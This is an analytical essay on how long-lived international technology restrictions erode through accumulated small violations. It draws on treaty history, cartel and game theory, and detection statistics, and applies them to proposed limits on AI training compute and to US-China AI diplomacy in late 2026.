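# How long-lived international technology restrictions erode through accumulated small violations

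## What an international technology restriction is, and what counts as erosion

An international technology restriction is an agreement among states to limit or give up something they could otherwise make, own, test or sell. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to build nuclear weapons. CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies that operated without a treaty, kept a list from 1949 to 1994 of goods its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Such arrangements tend to last for decades, so a limit has time to weaken while it formally remains in force.

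A written limit does little unless states can tell whether others are keeping to it and can respond when they are not. *Regime* is the usual word for the rules, reporting duties, monitoring and responses that states use to hold one another to an agreed limit.

Regimes can fail with a bang, but they can also fail by small amounts. A *small violation* is a breach that does not by itself defeat the purpose of the limit. *Erosion* is the loss of a limit's effect through many small violations, or through rules that the parties loosen over time. Suppose twenty states each make 5.5 units of some chemical, 110 in all, and agree to come down to 5 each. If every one of them then makes 5.25, no state is more than 5 percent over its limit, and yet half of the agreed cut has vanished. (The same thing happens, with no violation at all, if the parties meet a few years later and raise the limit to 5.25.)

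### One violation, from start to finish

To illustrate the parts of a regime, suppose a treaty restricts production of an industrial solvent that damages the atmosphere, and Norland is a member state. The *limit* is how much each party may produce in a year, here 80 percent of its *baseline*. A baseline is the reference level against which the parties judge compliance, and this treaty uses each party's production in 2025. Norland reported 1,250 tonnes for that year, so it may now produce 1,000 tonnes a year. Parties have reason to dispute baselines because an inflated baseline raises the limit. If Norland overstated its 2025 production by 100 tonnes, it gained 80 tonnes a year of permitted production without exceeding its limit.

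In January 2030 two Norland factories begin making 80 tonnes a year more than the limit allows. Under this treaty the government is responsible for its firms' violations whether or not it knows about them.

*Self-reporting* comes next. In September 2031 Norland's environment ministry reports an apparently compliant 1,000 tonnes for 2030, and the treaty's secretariat adds it to the other parties' figures. The total is a bottom-up estimate, and it is only as accurate as those reports. *Independent monitoring* provides a check. In this case scientists sample the air at a few remote stations and calculate how much solvent the world must be emitting to explain their measurements, which gives a top-down estimate. The two totals don't match. The scientists need a few seasons of data to be confident in the gap, and they publish in July 2032. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of a violation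 to the first published or officially shared finding of it, which is thirty months in this case.

At this point everybody knows that someone is cheating, but not who. The scientists get readings from a station downwind of Norland, run them through a weather model, and in July 2033 identify the region where the two factories stand. The *attribution lag* is the further time it takes to trace the violation to a particular state or group of firms, in this case a year.

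The treaty's compliance committee can now make a *finding of non-compliance*, which formally charges a member on the basis of the scientific result. In the *response* that follows, the other parties threaten to stop trading the solvent with Norland, and Norland's police shut the factories in April 2034. The *response lag* is the time from attribution until the violation stops or is penalized. Here it is nine months, and the committee's deliberations take up much of that time.

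The violation lasted fifty-one months and produced 340 extra tonnes of solvent. (The example is loosely based on CFC-11, a banned gas whose unexplained emissions atmospheric scientists reported in 2018.) Whether fifty-one months is too long depends on the *response window*, the time a state has to act on another's violation before the damage or the advantage can no longer be undone. For a solvent, the window may be decades, since the parties can make up for 340 tonnes by cutting faster later. If Norland had spent the same fifty-one months on a weapon that takes two years to build, the regime would have been useless even while working exactly as designed, because Norland would have had the weapon before the violation ended.

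The lags also vary independently. If a state publicly announces its own violation, detection and attribution take no time, but the other parties may still take ten years to respond.

### What erosion is not

A *breakout* is a single large violation meant to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond. Iraq attempted one in 1990, after invading Kuwait, when it began a crash programme to extract bomb-grade uranium for a weapon from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The Gulf War cut the attempt short. In erosion, states are not trying to outpace a response, and they may not even think of themselves as working against the restriction.

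Lawful withdrawal also differs from erosion. In December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and it left the treaty in June 2002. Many people thought this was a bad decision, but it followed the treaty's rules, and Russia knew in advance when the limit would end.

A state can also misreport by honest mistake. Suppose Norland makes 950 tonnes one year but reports 900 because one factory's return arrived after the deadline. The report is wrong, but Norland has not exceeded the limit. To an outside observer, fraud produces the same gap between what a state reports and what someone else measures, and a state that has cheated will naturally say it made a mistake. No test separates the two cleanly, but honest errors should fall in both directions, and an honest ministry corrects them when someone points them out. If a state's errors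 always make its numbers look better, the other parties have reason to doubt that they are honest.

These categories can overlap. A state could build a hidden stock through years of small violations, then use it to break out months faster than its rivals had planned for. Violations that are small in any given year can therefore leave other states less time to respond.

### Why fisheries belong in the comparison

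Some of the best records of small violations come from fishing. Fishing quotas limit a catch rather than a technology, but the comparison is fair because the states involved face much the same situation. They share a limit that benefits them only if most of them respect it, and they count and report their own catch. Each gains by taking somewhat more than its share, while all of them bear the loss of the missing fish. *Overcatch*, meaning fish caught beyond a party's quota whether or not the party reports it, corresponds to Norland's extra 80 tonnes.

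The comparison is weaker in other respects. Fish breed, so the parties can often repair overcatch with a few years of lower quotas, whereas nobody can make an engineer forget how to build something. Overfishing also doesn't give a state a lead over its rivals that helps it win the next round. Fisheries therefore have nothing that resembles a breakout, and governments can be more relaxed about them than about weapons or advanced AI. Counting differs too, because thousands of boats land their catch at hundreds of ports, while the most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories and mostly sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power. Fisheries are therefore good evidence about incentives and about how governments treat each other's false reports, but rather poor evidence about how quickly inspectors would notice a hidden data centre.

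### What a limit on AI would count

The measure most often proposed for limiting AI is computing power, or compute. Developers train a model by running arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more operations generally give a more capable model. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing power above which an AI training run or a cluster of chips falls under a rule. The European Union's AI Act already sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that carries "systemic risk".

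The common unit for clusters is the *H100-equivalent*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typically used in training. The older A100 performs a bit under a third as many, so 10,000 A100s equal roughly 3,200 H100-equivalents. The unit is handy but somewhat crude. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, but its much larger memory makes it considerably faster at some jobs.

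Chips in a real training run reach perhaps 40 percent of their peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100. At that speed, a training run at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 days on one chip. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish in 29 days, while a cluster of 1,000 would need most of a year. Proposals tend to limit clusters as well as training runs because a developer who can hide only a small cluster has to keep it hidden for a long time.

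An agreement limiting AI development would probably cap the size of training runs, require states to declare every cluster above some number of H100-equivalents, and open those clusters to some kind of inspection. It might also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these let a developer reach the same capability with less compute and so stay under the cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft along these lines. Governments have instead been discussing emergency telephone lines and rules for how armies may use AI.

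### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No international agreement limits AI development. The United States and China have an arrangement to talk. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

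The summit did produce two smaller results, which the White House announced late on the last evening. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Neither government has publicly explained what would count as an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a summit with no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the habit of working-level contact.

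Even the name of the technology is a little unsettled. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (researchers normally use the word only for systems far beyond human ability). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state agency's English report of the same outcome, used "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but the parties to a binding limit would have to agree on what they were limiting.

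Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the contents of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised them as shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a repost of other coverage and so a weaker source, adds that there was no commitment to slow AI development, which is consistent with everything else on the record.

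Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Bessent gave the only specific item the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, a dispute that Ng described as unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The chip rules restrict AI development, but they are not a shared limit because one side imposes them on the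 other.

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the US-China AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would at least be a step towards rules.

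The more ambitious proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November as the aim of the United Kingdom's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And the public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands.

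This sketches two parts of a regime, self-reporting and independent monitoring. So far it has no numerical limit or baseline, nobody to make a finding of non-compliance, and no response if one is made. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as part of verification, and they caution that the methods for checking such claims vary in maturity. "Humans must always retain control" is not yet something an inspector could check, but a ceiling on training compute would come much closer.

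Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Given what Kratsios and Trump have said, American support for any limits looks doubtful for now. An early indication may come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised that, before then, it will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

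## Why small violations pay and how they spread

Norland made 80 tonnes too much solvent, and the other parties caught it. A more careful government would have stopped at about 45. Call the excess over the limit *v*, the gain from it *g(v)*, the chance that the other parties catch it *p(v)*, and the loss if they do *L(v)*. Exceeding the limit pays when

*g(v)* > *p(v)* × *L(v)*

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, set much the same standard for treaties: the punishment must be at least as large as the violator's gain. A penalty equal to the harm done to the other parties can be too small to deter if the violator gained more than they lost. When detection is uncertain, the penalty must be larger still.

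Much then depends on how *p* changes with *v*. Suppose the other parties treat any excess under 50 tonnes as an honest reporting error unless they receive a tip-off, which is rare. Norland earns $10,000 on each extra tonne and would lose $5 million in trade if the others caught it.

| Tonnes over the limit | Gain | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.20m | 2% | $0.10m | +$0.10m |
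| 45 | $0.45m | 2% | $0.10m | +$0.35m |
| 80 | $0.80m | 40% | $2.00m | −$1.20m |
| 300 | $3.00m | 95% | $4.75m | −$1.75m |

Norland's most profitable violation is just under 50 tonnes, the largest it can make before the risk of detection rises. Raising the penalty is a clumsy deterrent because, at a 2 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $22.5 million, fifty times the gain, to make a 45-tonne violation unprofitable. Better measurement works more directly, since halving the reporting error would roughly halve the most profitable violation.

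Evidence from fishing gives this arithmetic some support. *Factors influencing compliance of closed fishing season* cites studies of small-scale fishers in Ghana who broke limits on fishing effort because they were unlikely to be caught and the penalties were mild. But these were individuals deciding about their own income, and a government usually has more to consider.

### Salami tactics

A party that goes 45 tonnes over its limit without trouble may try 60 the next year. This is usually called "salami tactics", a name that comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), he claimed in the late 1940s to have defeated rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

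In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the method with a child whose parent has forbidden going in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single movement seems worth an argument. Schelling argues that most commitments have a threshold below which nobody acts on them, and that nobody knows exactly where it lies. A state can therefore test the limit with a small violation, which it calls an accident if it meets resistance and which otherwise sets a precedent for going a bit further.

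Measurement error blurs even a definite limit such as 1,000 tonnes, which should otherwise be harder to weaken through small violations than a rule like "don't go in the water". Unlike salami tactics, erosion doesn't need a plan.

The tactic can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time before misjudging how much the United States would tolerate. A state that can't respond to every small violation can respond to some unpredictably, which Schelling likened to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". If the parties in Norland's case fully investigated one in ten small discrepancies, chosen at random, the chance of detection at 45 tonnes would rise from 2 to about 12 percent. The expected loss would rise to about $0.6 million, and the violation would no longer pay.

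### When the only penalty is to end the agreement

All of this assumes that the other parties would impose the penalty. Often their only penalty is to abandon the agreement, which is far too large a response to a small breach. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes a Cold War example. NATO threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with everything it had, including nuclear weapons. Such a threat still allows steps too small to trigger it.

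*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development, where the only response to a secret advance is to restart the race. In its illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without being caught gets 3.2, and its rival, if it keeps pausing, gets 0.6. Because a country that is caught gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The threat to restart the race is credible because a country that discovers its rival's advance would rather have 1.0 than 0.6.

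Gan's model covers only one large advance, but the same numbers can be applied to small violations. Suppose the rival conducts a few forbidden training runs that reduce the compliant country's payoff by 0.1, to 2.4. Restarting the race would leave that country with only 1.0, so it will protest and keep the 2.4. The rival could take about fifteen such steps before racing looked like the better option. A far-sighted government would foresee this, but foresight would help little without a smaller penalty than restarting the race.

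Something like this happened to the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. It let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones its officials knew about or suspected. States do sometimes use the large penalty of withdrawing, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty on missiles in 2019, but withdrawal also ends the limit.

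### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Even a party willing to punish violations has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Economists have studied this problem in cartels, in which firms secretly agree to hold down output and keep prices high. A cartel is a decent stand-in for a treaty because no court will enforce the firms' agreement.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that someone has cheated, or just that customers are buying less. In their solution, the firms restrict output as long as the price stays above some trigger. When it falls below, they all raise output for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restricting it. Price wars therefore break out whenever demand is weak, even though nobody cheats. The firms can't excuse these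 false alarms, because that would give them a reason to cheat.

The solvent treaty faces the same dilemma. Suppose that scientists' estimate of total production has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3 percent, and that the parties suspend the treaty for a year if the estimate exceeds the limit by more than a set trigger. With a strict trigger of 3 percent, they have a 16 percent chance of a false alarm each year and an 82 percent chance of at least one in ten years. With a lenient trigger of 9 percent, they would have a false alarm about once every 740 years on average, but if they really did produce 3 percent too much, they would set off the trigger in only about one year in 44.

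A lenient trigger can still deter cheating if the punishment is severe enough. Deterrence also depends on how much a small excess raises the chance of punishment. Under the strict trigger, the first tenth of a percent over the limit raises that chance by about 0.8 percentage points. Under the lenient one, it adds only about 0.015 points, so the punishment has to be more than fifty times as severe to deter equally well. The lenient trigger is still the better choice, because it punishes innocent parties so rarely that their average harm over the years is less than half what it would be under the strict trigger.

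Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) proved a more general result in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*. When all firms suffer alike, an optimal scheme needs only two levels of output, and the price determines which comes next. Their later paper, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), calls the underlying property "bang-bang". The intuition, which Pearce gives in a passage in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), an economist's blog post, is that a trigger that goes off more often but carries a milder punishment separates good behaviour from bad less reliably.

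So the theory favours rare, drastic punishments, which governments hesitate to use on small violations. The threat is self-enforcing in the theory because a firm that expects the others to flood the market has no reason to limit its own output. But governments can talk to each other and agree to drop the punishment.

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested in a laboratory how noise affects cooperation. Pairs of students repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and after each round they saw only a noisy signal of what had happened. Cooperation fell as the noise increased. As the students gained experience, they cooperated more when there was little noise and less when there was a lot. Most of them seem to have cooperated only if the latest signal was above some level. The students could only cooperate or not, so the experiment can't show whether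 noise encourages small violations in particular.

Real cartels have also had trouble sustaining collusion. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that a 1994 study of an American railroad cartel of the 1880s found secret price cutting, and price wars too weak to deter it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount in *Impossibility of Collusion* that the makers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by setting and monitoring a target price, but this failed amid accusations over who was responsible for the low prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, examined markets where firms can see one another's sales but not their prices. In their model, punishing every firm alike could not sustain any collusion, but firms could collude if those that sold more than their quota compensated those that sold less. This is a reason for a treaty to measure each party separately,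 since a world total can only justify punishing everyone.

### How one violation leads to another

Violations spread most simply through the market. Suppose a paint maker in Norland earns $1 on each can using a legal substitute, and a competitor abroad saves $2 a can by using the restricted solvent. If the competitor cuts its price by $1.50, the honest firm would lose money on every can it sold at that price. It can give up customers, start cheating, or ask its government not to enforce the restriction. More cheating also stretches the inspectors, so *p* falls for everybody. Violations by solvent producers are somewhat self-limiting, because extra supply lowers the price of the illegal solvent and makes the next producer's violation less profitable. But that lower price makes cheating more profitable for the paint makers who buy it.

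Violations can also spread because people comply on the condition that others do. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen while their starting sum of 20 money units fell by one each second. The rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost them about half their money, nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Between 55 and 70 percent of participants followed it anyway. In another experiment, participants could see what others did. Seeing others break the rule made them more likely to break it too, but rule-breaking stayed moderate.

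Seeing others' behavior seems mainly to spread violations, not compliance. In experiments with 3,226 Americans, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, found that people complied less after seeing a violation but did not comply more after seeing compliance. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had people play a repeated game in which they could contribute to a common good. A significant fraction of those who began by matching others' contributions ended up contributing nothing whatever the others did, and hardly anyone changed the other way.

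Violations can also grow as they spread. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* reports an experiment with 750 people in which many of those who saw a minor violation copied it, and a minority went further. Its simulations suggest that even a few such people can tip a group from general compliance into general rule-breaking.

It isn't settled why cooperation declines in public-goods games. Disappointed cooperators may be giving up on the others. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* argues instead that players are just learning what benefits them. The difference matters for a treaty because evidence that most parties comply could reassure a disappointed cooperator but would not sway a state that has learned that cheating benefits it.

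People playing for small sums on a website are also very different from foreign ministries. The experiments are probably a better guide to how factory managers and ship captains behave, since they hear what their competitors get away with. Governments are few, they deliberate, and they can respond to a violation in ways that an online participant can't.

If governments do comply conditionally, the outcome can depend on small differences between them. In a hypothetical group of twenty states, one cheats regardless, another cheats once it sees one violator, another once it sees two, and so on up to nineteen. A single violation then brings down the whole agreement. But if the second state waits until it sees two violators, no state follows the first. Publishing a violation and then doing nothing can therefore be worse than missing it, because the other parties now know that someone cheated and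 went unpunished.

Finally, the parties may start measuring compliance against what everyone actually does. Suppose Norland may produce 1,000 tonnes, makes 1,050, and hears no complaint because 5 percent is within the usual tolerance. If the parties take 1,050 as the new baseline and set the next limit equal to it, another tolerated 5 percent brings production to 1,102.5 tonnes. After ten years it is

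1,000 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1,629 tonnes,

or 63 percent above the original limit, although Norland never exceeded the limit then in force by more than 5 percent. Its extra production over the decade comes to about 3,200 tonnes. With a fixed baseline, the same tolerance would have allowed 500.

Few treaties would reset the baseline every year, and the interval between resets makes a large difference. If the parties reset it only once, after five years, production in the tenth year is about 10 percent over the original limit. An official can also reset the baseline without anyone deciding to, by comparing this year's figure with last year's instead of with the treaty limit.

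### Why most states might comply anyway

Many scholars of international law think this whole picture is too gloomy. Downs and colleagues call them the "managerial school", and quote Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes as leading members. The managerialists observe that states generally keep their agreements, and that enforcement has had little to do with it. When states do fall short, the usual causes are vague treaty language, governments that lack the means to comply, or economic and social changes beyond their control. (The managerialists accordingly prefer assistance to punishment.)

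A state might have good reasons to comply even when it would gain from cheating. A government with a reputation for breaking its word will find it harder to get the next agreement. Many states also write their treaty duties into domestic law, which courts and civil servants then apply routinely, without asking each year whether the treaty still benefits the state. The traffic-light experiments also support this, since more than half of the participants followed a pointless rule at their own expense.

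Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it proves much, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign ones that require little of them. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In their model of two states with 100 percent tariffs, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods can support a 5 percent tariff cut. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent. They concede that some arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, including START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, but point out that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time.

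This reply seems right about demanding limits, which are the ones that would matter for AI, but it doesn't rule out reputation or domestic law as deterrents. Damage to a state's reputation is part of *L*, the loss it suffers if the others catch it, so reputation does little to deter an excess that passes for a reporting error. Domestic law, by contrast, can raise *p*, because an auditor with access to Norland's factory records may find the 45 tonnes that foreign scientists can't see.

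## Why small violations are found late

The other parties may never detect Norland's extra 45 tonnes from one year's figures, but they can keep the figures and add them up. A single report that is 45 tonnes too low looks like a clerical error, but ten in a row look deliberate. Even a careful violator therefore has limited time before being detected, though that time increases steeply as the violation gets smaller.

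### How long detection takes

Suppose a state exceeds its limit by a steady *x* tonnes a year and reports that it has complied. Each year a monitor makes its own estimate of the state's production, with a typical error of *σ* tonnes. After *T* years, the gaps between the estimates and the reports add up to about *xT*. The monitor's errors add up as well, but some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is only *σ*√*T*. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total gap reaches *z* typical errors, detection comes when

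*xT* = *zσ*√*T*

Solving for *T* gives the detection time, and multiplying by *x* gives the excess accumulated by then:

*T* = (*zσ*/*x*)²

*xT* = *z*²*σ*²/*x*

With *z* = 2 and *σ* = 5 tonnes, the results are as follows.

| Excess per year (tonnes) | Years to detection | Total excess by then (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Halving the size of a violation quadruples the time it takes to detect, and so doubles the damage done before anyone knows about it. If the monitor halves its measurement error, both the time and the damage fall to a quarter.

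Suppose scientists can estimate Norland's annual production with a typical error of 60 tonnes. They would detect an excess of 80 tonnes a year after about two and a quarter years, when it had reached 180 tonnes. They would need seven years to detect an excess of 45 tonnes a year, which by then would total 320 tonnes. Attribution and response took another 21 months in Norland's case, which would narrow the difference somewhat by bringing the totals to about 320 and 400 tonnes. Because of this delay, large violations can also do harm even though they are easy to detect. At 300 tonnes a year, the first annual estimate would reveal the violation, but Norland would make another 525 tonnes before the police arrived.

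The results in the table are less worrying if the violator needs a fixed amount of something. A state that wants 40 tonnes can't expect to get them undetected in less than 16 years, because going faster would set off the alarm before it had them all. If the response window is shorter than 16 years, slowing the violator down may be nearly as good as stopping it.

The formula makes detection look easier than it is. It assumes that the monitor knows how large its errors are, that they average out to zero, that each year's error is independent of the last, and that the monitor starts adding up the gaps in the year the violation begins. Even then, the total gap has only about an even chance of being over the alarm threshold in year *T*. The formula also assumes that the excess is steady, but this matters less. If the excess varies, the hidden total at the time of the alarm is still about *zσ*√*T*,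 so later detection still means more damage.

### Errors that don't cancel

Small violations are found late mostly because people assume that errors average out to zero. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, distinguishes random error, which shrinks with repeated measurement, from systematic error, which does not. For example, a scale that reads 1 percent low will still read 1 percent low on the thousandth weighing.

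Suppose the monitor's method understates production by a constant *b*. The average gap is then *x* − *b* instead of *x*, and detection takes

*T* = (*zσ*/(*x* − *b*))²

With *b* = 2.5 and the other numbers as before, an excess of 5 tonnes a year takes 16 years to detect instead of 4, by which time it totals 80 tonnes instead of 20. An excess of 2.5 tonnes a year leaves an average gap of zero, so more years of data will not reveal it. A bias in the state's reports can hide an excess in the same way. If everyone accepts that Norland's factory meters read 2.5 tonnes low, a real excess of 2.5 tonnes can be mistaken for the meter error.

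A monitor can reduce the bias by testing its instruments on a known quantity, though some unknown bias usually remains. Its method can also introduce bias. Researchers check the world's reported carbon dioxide emissions by comparing them with what the air, land and oceans have absorbed. Bennedsen (2019), in *Designing a statistical procedure for monitoring global carbon dioxide emissions*, warns that some estimates of the land and ocean share are themselves based on the reported emissions. With such estimates, the totals would agree even if countries lied.

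Errors can also persist partly from one year to the next. If half of each year's error carries over, the errors cancel more slowly, and detection takes roughly three times as long. Bennedsen found this kind of persistence in the carbon data, but no sign of systematic misreporting up to 2019.

Natural variation can hide small violations. *Towards real-time verification of CO2 emissions* (Peters, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2017) attributes the record rises in atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2015 and 2016 mainly to El Niño, whose heat and drought left plants absorbing less. Reported fossil fuel emissions stayed flat in those years, so the rises could have been mistaken for large-scale cheating. The paper puts the typical yearly mismatch between reported emissions and atmospheric measurements at 3 billion tonnes, against total emissions of about 41 billion. The Paris Agreement reviews the world's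 progress every five years, but if emissions growth fell from 1 percent a year to zero, the difference could take 10 years to detect in the atmosphere with 68 percent probability, and 20 years with 95 percent.

### The price of false alarms

A plain running total has another weakness, which is that nobody knows when a violation will start. If Norland complies for thirty years and then cheats, thirty years of random error are already in the total and may hide the first years of cheating. A *cumulative-sum test* deals with this by discarding the uneventful past. Each year the monitor takes the new gap, subtracts an allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

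*S*(this year) = max(0, *S*(last year) + gap − *k*)

The monitor keeps a running sum of each year's excess over the expected level, minus an allowance, and raises the alarm when the sum passes a limit *h*. The allowance pulls the sum back towards zero in honest years, and the sum climbs once cheating starts. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the excess the monitor most wants to catch. A smaller allowance suits smaller violations but makes the monitor slower to detect large ones.

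With the same error of 5 tonnes, a monitor looking for an excess of 5 tonnes a year would set the allowance *k* at 2.5 tonnes and might set the limit *h* at 25. The sum then rises by an average of 2.5 tonnes in each year of cheating. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, gives an average detection time of 10.4 years for these settings, by which point the violator has made 52 extra tonnes. If the violator halves its excess to 2.5 tonnes a year, the allowance cancels it, and the sum reaches the limit only by chance. By a standard approximation, detection then takes about 38 years on average, and the violator makes 95 extra tonnes. The smaller violation therefore still produces nearly twice as much excess before it is detected, and both totals are more than double those from the simple formula.

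Accepting the extra delay lets the monitor keep false alarms below one in 400 years for each state it watches. The rate needs to be this low because a treaty can have 150 members, and even at one false alarm per 400 years for each of them, the monitor would wrongly accuse somebody every two or three years.

In Bennedsen's simulations, a monitor that tolerates more false alarms detects cheating sooner. Every country reports cutting its emissions by about 7 percent a year, but countries responsible for a fifth of the 2019 total secretly make no cuts. If the monitor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over thirty years, it detects the deception after 12 years on average. By then, the hidden emissions would equal about 85 percent of the world's 2019 emissions. If it accepts a 32 percent chance, the average falls to 7 years. When the cheating countries' share is a tenth or less, the deception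 is hard to detect at either setting. The simulated countries follow unrealistically smooth paths, and Bennedsen cautions against taking the numbers too literally. An alarm would also be a reason to re-examine the climate models before accusing anyone.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have had to set numerical standards for detecting violations. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group worked for several years on how to quantify the agency's objective. It identified four things that needed a figure: the amount of material that matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, the risk of detection a violator should face, and the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

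The relevant amount is the *significant quantity*, roughly the least material with which a state might be able to make a bomb. The timeliness goals are based on the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts, and so is in effect the time available to respond.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
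| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency now plans inspections state by state, so the intervals vary. For plutonium metal, the timeliness goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in principle finish the weapon parts between two inspections. The timeliness goals are meant for *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. *Protracted diversion*, the removal of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, may show only when the plant balances its material accounts, usually once a year.

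Closing the books means calculating the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies. In a plant that handles powders and liquids it almost never is, even if everyone is honest, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore investigate if MUF exceeds two or three standard deviations of its expected error, generally aiming for a false-alarm rate of around 1 percent.

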